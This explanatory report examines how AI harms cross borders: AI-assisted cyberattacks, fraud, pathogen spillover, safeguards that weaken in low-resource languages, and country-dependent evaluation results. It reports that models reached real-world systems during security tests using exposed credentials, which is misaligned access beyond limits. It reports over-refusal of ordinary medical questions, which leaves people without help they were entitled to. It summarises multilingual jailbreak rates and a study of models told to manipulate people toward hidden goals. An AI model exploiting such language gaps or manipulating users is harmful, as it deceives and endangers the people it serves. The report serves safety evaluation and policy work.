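On November 24, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The link to AI is fairly firm, because organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks, and the officials named six of these. But they did not say how many incidents there were or which country the attacks came from. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they also wrote that the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability.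 Attacks did become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some of the victims might therefore have been attacked anyway, only later or by fewer people.

The British evidence is also very recent. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 3, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly found flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The accounts may differ because victims took weeks to report attacks, or because the earlier statements referred to cyberattacks as a whole. The NCSC's statement is better evidence that attackers now use these tools than that total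 harm has grown by any particular amount.

Japan has the clearest figure for damage. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that attacks on company systems there rose sharply, particularly from October on. Over roughly half a year, breaches exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population. That total doesn't show how many attacks there were, because a single break-in can expose millions of records.

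Cyberattacks in Japan are less clearly linked to AI than those in Britain. Nippon.com describes many of the attacks as AI-powered, while Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) says only that people believe attackers have begun to use AI. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) concludes from three cases that AI helped the hackers work on a larger scale, but old systems and weak security remained key to their success.

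According to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, the language once made Japanese companies difficult targets for overseas hackers, and AI has removed that obstacle. If this is right, Japan's exposure rose because of what models could do for people elsewhere, whether or not anyone in Japan used them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish where these attackers were. Sim and Teo (2026) report in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* that South Korea suffered a similar wave in the same weeks.

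The American evidence comes from an FBI warning of December 5, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*. (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.) The warning describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The link to AI is firm here too, because ARTEX can leave traces, such as its name in the label that identifies the attacking software. Attackers can change that label, however.

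The origin of these campaigns is much less clear. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no groups and announced no arrests. The agency listed internet addresses that attackers had used, but warned that cloud companies may since have reassigned them to harmless customers. Even a correct address shows only where the server was, and the attacker may have been somewhere else.

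The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also had difficulty identifying the source of an attack on itself. On October 22 it detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. The EU's cybersecurity team is said to have found signs of ARTEX. The Commission confirmed in November that the attack involved AI, but it had not publicly identified the model, the user or the country behind it. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) describes the attacker as an unknown individual or group.

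Only the Japanese evidence measures the damage, and its link to AI is loose. The British and American warnings have a firm link to AI. Together they make it very likely that AI-assisted attacks became more common in several countries at about the same time. But they can't show the share of harm from foreign users that reaches a given country, the number that mattered most in the worked example, because that requires knowing where the attackers were.

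### Fraud and influence campaigns

A fraudster in one country can use a model to write to people in another in their own language, answer their replies or imitate a relative's voice. The victim then sends money to an account that may be in a third country. The victim's local police learn of the loss, but neither they nor the victim can easily tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. An assessment based on police reports would therefore include the harm without connecting it to any model.

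The EU's AI Act relies on developers to limit misuse, so it offers Europeans little protection against a fraudster using a model that is not on the EU market. *Risk without borders*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, compared the Act with nine kinds of malicious use and found that it covers fraud only indirectly. The Act's labeling duties may make impersonation less convincing, but they don't prevent it, and a fraudster has no reason to comply with them. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use.

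An influence campaign also depends on an online platform. Its organizers choose a country, have a model write posts that sound local, and spread them through fake accounts. A territorial assessment can work fairly well here. Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform has to assess the effects of its service on elections in the Union, wherever the posts were written. The platform can see the accounts but usually can't tell which model wrote the posts. The model's developer may see the requests but not which posts spread. Neither can easily find out whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

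The Elcano Royal Institute notes that the AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and requires labels on deepfakes, but doesn't prevent a chatbot from tailoring its persuasion to one person. The Digital Services Act covers part of that gap. Both laws are harder to apply to private conversations with a chatbot outside any large platform, because those conversations leave no public posts for an assessor to examine.

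### Biological harm

An infectious pathogen spreads to people nobody chose as victims, whereas fraudsters and hackers choose theirs. A user in one country might get a model's help designing the pathogen, produce it in a second country and release it in a third. Travelers would then carry it further, so even if the first victims lived near the place of release, most of the eventual victims could live elsewhere.

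An assessment of only local users could miss most of the deaths a country should expect. Suppose the pathogen eventually spreads evenly around the world and country A has 5% of the world's people. Country A then suffers 5% of the deaths wherever the outbreak begins. As in the worked example, 90% of the model's users live abroad. If users everywhere are equally likely to cause an outbreak, users abroad account for 90% of A's expected deaths.

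Both assumptions are crude. The few users with the skill and the wish to do this are unlikely to be spread evenly, and vaccines, hospitals and border closures would change how many people died in each country. But the result doesn't depend on A's 5% share. For any harm that spreads evenly, the foreign share of a country's risk equals the share of dangerous users who live abroad, and for most countries, nearly all of them probably do.

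According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the AI Act covers the risk of a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons only through its general duties for the most capable models. The institute considers the international conventions against these weapons the main safeguard. Those conventions bind states, so a person acting alone with a model's help falls mostly under the criminal law of the country they are in.

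### What if the model is not on sale in the country it could harm?

This question came up in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted instead of offering to the general public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities in April, so the British government could learn what it was capable of without having any say over its release. Mythos 5, a later model, was still available only to approved organizations after a US directive in June restricted foreigners' access, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

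A model can harm people in a country where nobody is allowed to buy it. An approved user elsewhere could misuse it or lose control of their login details, or someone could steal the weights. Harm can also occur without any user. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Such a test isn't tied to any market that a territorial assessment could cover, and the system the model reaches may be anywhere.

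Restricted access also affects defenders, because organizations with a capable model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems while those in other countries have to wait. But organizations in any country can install the patches that software projects publish. The project that maintains Linux, which runs on a large share of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026, according to Martin. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers organizations that are slow to update.

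The European Commission's powers over such a model depend on whether anyone has placed it on the Union market. The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying a single bank in Frankfurt would probably be enough. If nobody in the Union has access, the developer does not have to send the Commission a Model Report, and the Commission has nothing to withdraw or recall. It can still question a company that sells other models in Europe, but the company could presumably decline to answer questions about the model it does not offer there.

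South Korea's authorities have a stronger legal claim because their law also applies to conduct abroad, but it would be hard to enforce. To collect a fine from a company without an office, customers or assets in Korea, they would need help from the company's home government. International law on transboundary harm might support a complaint against that government, but not directly against the company.

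An authority has much more power at the victim's end of the chain. It can require hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses even if it doesn't know which model an attacker used. The NCSC officials wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. An authority can also prosecute attackers if it can identify and catch them, because EU law makes cyberattacks a crime whatever tool is used.

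So the more dangerous a developer considers a model, the less a foreign regulator may be able to learn about it. But withholding a dangerous model keeps it from most of the people who would misuse it, which probably protects foreigners better than selling it generally and publishing an assessment would. A government that is not among the approved users mainly lacks information, and the British tests show that it can get some without regulating the developer.

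### Harms that stay where the model is used

Many harms occur close to where the model is used. If a chatbot tells a patient in Lyon to take the wrong dose, the harm occurs in Lyon. If a company uses a model that ranks women below equally qualified men, the victims are its job applicants, most of whom probably live nearby. People who make fake nude images often target a classmate or a former partner. An assessment that covers only a country's own users would include nearly all such cases in that country.

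The same fault can hurt patients in fifty countries at once without harm spreading from one country to another. Each country's share of the harm occurs within its borders, so fifty national assessments could in principle find all of it. Tran argues that cross-border harm is inherent in how companies build and supply AI, and will probably become more frequent and more severe. But Tran's broad definition includes cases in which only the developer is abroad, and the developer's location is a poor guide to how far the harm spreads.

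Fraud and cyberattacks cross borders more readily than the harm to the patient in Lyon, but less readily than the pathogen. A fraudster who knows the local banks, tax office and accents has an advantage that a model may reduce but not remove, so some fraud in any country will probably remain domestic. Distance matters less to a hacker, who needs only an internet connection and a weakness in the target's system. A regulator that applied one spillover rate to every risk would overstate the share of harm that comes from use abroad for hiring software and greatly understate it for pathogens.

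## Do safeguards hold equally well in every language?

Safeguards usually hold best in English, but how much weaker they are in other languages depends on the model. Some models refuse nearly every harmful request in all the languages researchers have tried. Another model refused 100 out of 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 out of 100 in Somali. A few commercial models give more harmful answers in English than in languages with far less training text.

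A territorial assessment can miss such differences, because assessors have little reason to test languages that few people in the territory speak. Most of the people who get worse answers as a result live elsewhere. Deliberate misuse is a wider problem, because a user in Sweden can use a translation program to write to a model in Swahili, and the victim can be anywhere.

Most studies measure the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. They compare English with low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing models. In 2023, Yong and colleagues showed that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests much more often in low-resource languages than in English, as Faruna recounts in *LSR* (2026). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer tests are better evidence about current safeguards.

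### A joint test by government institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a test in ten languages with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The full set had 699 prompts per language, 251 of them jailbreaks.

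The testers gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and labelled them "Model A" and "Model B" in the published results without revealing which was which. Another AI model judged the answers, then human annotators checked them, and the annotator's verdict counted when the two disagreed. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm, whether or not the model refused.

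On average, Model A answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and Model B 73.7%. Results in other languages were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, lagged behind English.

A gap of that size can still be serious. If a model answers acceptably 90% of the time in English and 78% of the time in another language, its rate of unacceptable answers more than doubles, from 10% to 22%.

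Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages. Surprisingly, English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best language by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

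Vij and colleagues show the overall rates by language only in a chart, but the national teams give more detailed results:

| Language | Result | Automated judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | In Japan's own run, jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% and 33% of the time on the two models, against 26.3% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Telugu | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English | 15.0% |
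| Mandarin | The models handled 65% and 67% of jailbreak prompts acceptably | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable where the English answer was acceptable; no jailbreak prompts | 8.9% |
| French | About 1% from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points within a category | 5% or less |
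| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English; no jailbreak prompts | 5% or less |
| Malay | Safeguards generally weaker than in English | 5% or less |

Cantonese and Farsi look better partly because their teams left out the hardest category. The models also struggled with some of the languages themselves. When prompted in Cantonese, one model answered entirely in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time. The Telugu annotator thought the safest response to most prompts would have been to admit not understanding the language, which the models almost never did.

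The results come from a single run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. The models are also old. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) first described the exercise in February 2025, so the test is weak evidence about models released in 2026. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, since the main aim was to work out how to run such tests.

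### Much lower refusal rates in African languages

Faruna tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a West African language with about 2 million speakers.

These figures are rough. Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven percentage points. The English prompts asked for similar help but were not translations, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as harmful help.

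Faruna's summary score for Igala also doesn't match its definition. Faruna defines the score as the share of English refusals that disappear in the other language, or 1 − (refusal rate in that language ÷ refusal rate in English). That formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but Faruna reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. Faruna does document a harmful answer in each of the four languages, so the weakness is real, though its size is uncertain.

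Dahir (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *SomaliBench Eval*, using 100 harmful English prompts and their native-checked Somali translations. Dahir sorted the answers of four small open-weight models into refusals, harmful help and unclear output, such as gibberish or text in an unrelated language.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
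|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 points, but its rate of harmful answers rose by only 12. Compared with English, Aya refused far less often in Somali but also gave less harmful help. Most of the answers that replaced refusals were unusable.

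Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts to test how well they handled the language. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of these and the other three to 2% or fewer. Gemma also refused more of the harmful Somali prompts than the others did, but it produced all nine harmful answers that were in coherent Somali. Being weak in a language therefore makes a model partly safe by accident. As models improve in Somali, that protection will disappear, and their refusals will have to improve at least as fast.

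*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. Models often answered unsafe requests instead of refusing them, but the answers were too poor to be useful.

Azime and colleagues also tested filter models, which label a request as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. The filters did worse at this than general-purpose models. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less on a measure that combines missed dangers with false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, since about half of the prompts were harmful, so these filters would add little protection in the languages tested.

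### The gap also exists inside the European Union

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested open-weight models in 12 official EU languages, with 1,400 AI-written harmful prompts in each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer less than 1% of the time in English and German, 15.4% of the time in Lithuanian and 34.6% in Latvian.

A company that tested this model only in English, German and French would find harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests. It wouldn't notice that the model gave harmful answers to about a third of requests in Latvian. An assessment can therefore miss a gap between languages even if it covers exactly the territory the law requires.

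Safeguards can hold about equally well across languages. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B gave harmful answers to less than 2% of requests in all 12 languages. It usually refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in, which prevents harm but doesn't help someone who can't read English. Mistral-Nemo, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 37.6% of requests in English and 31.7% in Latvian, so its main problem was weak safeguards in general.

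Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kanepajs and colleagues that covered all 24 official EU languages. It found that jailbreaks of GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in lower-resource languages.

### Commercial models don't all fail in the same direction

Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University collected 1.9 million responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They tested 61 configurations in ten languages. Most of the configurations were the same 16 models with different settings for how varied their answers are. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

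GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of Claude's five. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that failure to understand the other languages explained only about 2% of Grok's responses. In the pairs of responses they read, Grok typically gave detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

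To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used a method from educational testing, which estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. They model the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. The parameter β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The parameter α sets how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

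The formula helps explain why the same language can cause a large gap in one model and a small one in another. If α is 1 and every other term except θ is zero, a robust model with θ = 3 answers safely 95% of the time and a weaker one with θ = 1 answers safely 73% of the time. If a new language adds a difficulty of 1, the robust model falls to 88% and the weaker one to 50%.

Some newer commercial models show hardly any gap between languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in each of the nine language set-ups.

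Models can also refuse too much in some languages. In *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical question answering, GPT-4o declined 2% of ordinary questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined only 0.06% across nine languages.

### Why the studies disagree

The joint test measured whether answers were acceptable, while Faruna and Dahir counted refusals. These measures can give very different results for the same answers. If only harmful help counts as failure, Llama's 93-point gap in Somali shrinks to 12 points, which is similar to the gaps in the joint test.

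Small models tend to have larger safety gaps between languages. In Slovenian, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests, compared with 5.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version. In English, the rates were 6.7% and 3.1%. But size is not the only factor, since gpt-oss-20B did far better than the slightly larger Mistral-Small in most of the languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested.

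French has much more training text than Igala, so a study of French should find a smaller gap in safeguards. Literal translations can change a prompt's meaning. In the joint test, one English prompt used the word "forge" for imitating handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word for copying. Translation quality explained very little of the variation that Zhang and colleagues found between prompts, but a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results.

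Automated judges can make models look safer or less safe than they are. In one part of Japan's review, annotators found 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, but the automated judge had passed 59 of those 111, which made the models look safer. Faruna's search for English phrases could make models look less safe by overlooking refusals in other languages.

Zhang and colleagues asked each configuration the same question ten times and found that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages. A model may refuse a request in Javanese on one attempt and answer it on the next. Testing each question only once can miss this, and a user who is refused can ask again.

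The evidence indicates that many models, particularly small open-weight ones, have weaker safeguards in some languages than in others, but it doesn't support a single figure for the gap. An assessor can't apply one study's rate to another model or language. Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm people suffer.

### Why safety training doesn't carry over fully

After a model learns language from text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that this safety training rarely takes place outside English, and when it does, it covers only a handful of widely used languages. Test material is also mostly in English. A survey by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Krasnodębska and colleagues, found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were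 entirely in English.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Khmer, it may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it without this triggering a refusal. The model's output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) investigated whether small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama fail to recognize harmful requests in low-resource languages or recognize them but fail to refuse. Across 23 languages, the models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

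Aziz and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, v, that points from harmless to harmful. For a new request with activations h, they calculated a harmfulness score, s = h · v, which is higher when the activations lie further in that direction.

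The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even though Aziz and colleagues derived v without using those languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the models normally refuse.

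When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harmfulness signal artificially, many of the missing refusals returned. This is good evidence that the signal affects behavior. The signal doesn't explain every failure, since some requests still got an answer after the change.

Dahir's results limit what one can conclude from the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues reported. The two studies used the same versions of all three models, and Gemma refused most in both. Dahir found that most of the Somali responses that should have been refusals were unclear output instead, so many of the non-refusals in Khmer or Yoruba may also be useless to someone who wants to cause harm. The model can detect that a request is harmful, fail to refuse it and still be unable to write a coherent answer.

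### What this means for repair

If a model already represents harmfulness in a language, developers may only need to lower its threshold for refusal rather than teach it again what is harmful. Aziz and colleagues did this with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They measured success by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. The difference rose from about 34 points before the change to 54.5 after it, with no significant loss of general ability on a standard test.

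Collecting so few examples is easy even for a language with little written text. But the method has worked only on three small models, and it needs access to the model's internal activations. A developer can use it in a service that it runs, but someone with a copy of an open-weight model can leave it out.

Safety training in more languages is another option. Krasnodębska and colleagues took versions of Llama with refusals disabled and trained them to refuse again. The 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian after training on English examples alone, compared with 1.5% after training on examples from all 12 languages. But the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better on average with English alone, so adding languages doesn't always help.

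Better coverage also seems to help with safeguards other than refusal. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied how readily models agree with users, even about illegal activities or drug use. They gave six open-weight models two prewritten replies in each of 38 languages, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and checked which reply each model rated more probable.

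All six models favored agreement more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points, and dangerous topics got no extra protection. Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M had almost no gap in the low-resource languages their developers had targeted, but both did much worse in languages outside that group, so training in Hindi may do little for Lao.

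Developers also need to know which safeguard failed. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether worse results outside English come from the model, the filters around it or both. Aziz and colleagues show a fault in the model, while Azime and colleagues show that filters can be weak too. Testing only the finished service can't separate these causes, and each needs its own fix.

How well safeguards hold across languages is least understood for the most dangerous uses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, public tests of advanced cyber abilities and of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are mostly in English. These tests may miss weak refusals in other languages, or knowledge that a model can draw only from non-English sources. Testing in another language requires people who know both the language and the weapons science, and export controls can restrict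 who may see the prompts. The industry has no standard for publishing the results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting them separately for each language, because a single average could hide a language in which the safeguards barely work.

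## Do test results from one country hold in another?

A test of whether a model can write working attack code should give about the same result in any country, because little in the task depends on location. Tests of how easily a model changes people's minds, or of how safe its advice is to follow, carry over much less well. In Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

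A test result from one country may not hold in another because the model behaves differently when it knows or guesses the user's country, or because people and institutions differ in how exposed they are to the same output. An assessor can check the model's behavior from anywhere by changing the country in the prompt, but needs people in the country concerned to study exposure.

Whether test results from one country hold in another is a question of what social scientists call external validity, which *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes as how far a study's findings hold for other populations, settings and times. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants rather than about AI in general. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* cites one survey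 study whose findings often held up despite unusual samples, and another in which selective dropout changed the results substantially.

Modest differences between countries can multiply into a large difference in harm. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of conversations in country A, 10% of users follow it, and doctors or pharmacists fail to catch 20% of the resulting mistakes. That makes 4 harms per 10,000 conversations. If the figures in country B are 3%, 20% and 50%, there are 30. Harm is then 7.5 times as high in B, but a test of the model's answers would show only the 1.5-fold difference in dangerous advice.

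### When the model knows the country

Companies often add the user's location to the text a model receives so that its answers are locally relevant. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested whether this also changes answers to requests that have nothing to do with place. They combined 100 open-ended prompts with 193 countries and gave the combinations to five models. The country appeared in a user profile before the request, in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), or in both.

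When given no location, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04% of answers. When given one, they mentioned it in 3.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the country in the system prompt only) to 31.7% (Llama 3.1-8B, with the country in both places). For example, when Qwen3-8B had to write a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, it compared time to a tide there. Even a profile with the location "Unknown" raised Llama's rate of place references to between 0.48% and 2.86%, so the profile format had some effect by itself.

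Col and Chan did not measure safety, and a stray mention of Kiribati is harmless. But if a company's service adds a location that its safety test leaves out, the test covers a slightly different system from the one people use.

In *Does Country Matter?* (2026), Munira and Kabir gave two small open-weight models the health records of 284 adults in Bangladesh and asked which had chronic kidney disease. Both models were right about 156 of them, 65 with the disease and 91 without. Munira and Kabir then changed only the country in those 156 records, trying 25 alternatives.

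Qwen3-8B still found all 65 cases when the country was India, Spain or the United States. It found 57 for France, 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway and Iceland. Mistral 7B never missed more than two cases, but it wrongly classed 20 of the 91 people without the disease as ill when the country was the United Arab Emirates. These differences did not match how common the disease is in each country.

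The study shows that changing a single word with no clinical content can change whether Qwen3 detects a patient's disease. It doesn't show that Qwen3 is less accurate for Norwegians overall. Both models had started with perfect scores on these 156 people, so changing the country could only make the results worse, and some of the other 128 people might have received a correct answer under a different country.

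Experiments that vary the user's stated nationality need a control, since almost any change to a prompt changes the answer a little. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, therefore included a neutral user. Stating the user's nationality changed the answers, but rarely in a consistent direction. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of answer pairs shifted toward the user's country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. Comparisons with the neutral user showed changes of a similar size, so part of the effect may come from describing a user at all.

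Naming a country doesn't guarantee that a model adapts well to it. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models answer children. Every model scored highest on cultural fit for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan and India. The scoring rules differed by country, so Nigeria's may have been easier to satisfy. These differences were unplanned, unlike safeguards that a developer deliberately varies by country.

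### When the model has to guess

People who ask how unemployment insurance works often don't say where they live. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as taxes, labor rights and pensions. They gave these to seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and an annotator classified all 2,520 answers by hand.

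When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern. Without added instructions, they assumed one country's rules less often. The American models assumed US rules in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts, and otherwise mostly compared countries or gave general principles. The prompts were bare phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", so the rates could be quite different in real conversations, where users give more context.

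Models also give American answers in other languages. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer. Coincidence would explain 26%, because some countries share the American rule. Many responses also gave the local answer, but in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced it. The models also favored larger countries over smaller ones with the same language, for instance Spain and Mexico over Honduras and Bolivia.

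A test result from one country can be misleading in another even when the model behaves identically in both. An American tester who asks in English how to file taxes may mark an answer based on US rules as correct. A Canadian who asks the same question gets the same answer, which is wrong in Canada. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants in Canada were correcting AI advice of this kind during the 2026 tax season.

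### The Google DeepMind manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people in different countries respond to a model. It reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. The 10,101 participants comprised 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

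Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated their support for a policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or stated a preference between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- In the explicit group, participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.
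- In the non-explicit group, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive.
- In the control group, participants turned over information cards and had no contact with an AI.

The control cards were as one-sided as the model, so the experiment measures how much more a conversation with the model influences people than a biased leaflet would. The control doesn't show what people would think if nobody tried to influence them.

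Akbulut and colleagues measured two kinds of belief change. A participant's belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the nearer end of the scale, for example from 40 to 20 or lower. It counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favored.

The researchers also measured whether participants would commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. Participants could also commit money, by giving up part of their bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or by staking a bonus on their chosen investment. The researchers had invented all the charities, funds and supplements, and disclosed this afterwards.

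The table compares the control and explicit groups, with all three countries combined. The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in the explicit group divided by the odds in the control group, so 1 means no difference.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Explicit group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
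| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the cards were already unusually persuasive. In the policy conversations, it used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet across all domains, the groups with and without that instruction did not differ significantly on nine of the twelve outcomes. An assessor can count manipulative phrases in a model's output anywhere, but the count is a poor predictor of the model's effect on people.

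### How the three countries differed

Four measures in each of three domains give 12 comparisons for each pair of countries. India differed significantly in 22 of its 24 comparisons with the UK and the US. The two exceptions were both with the UK, on flipped beliefs in policy and in finance.

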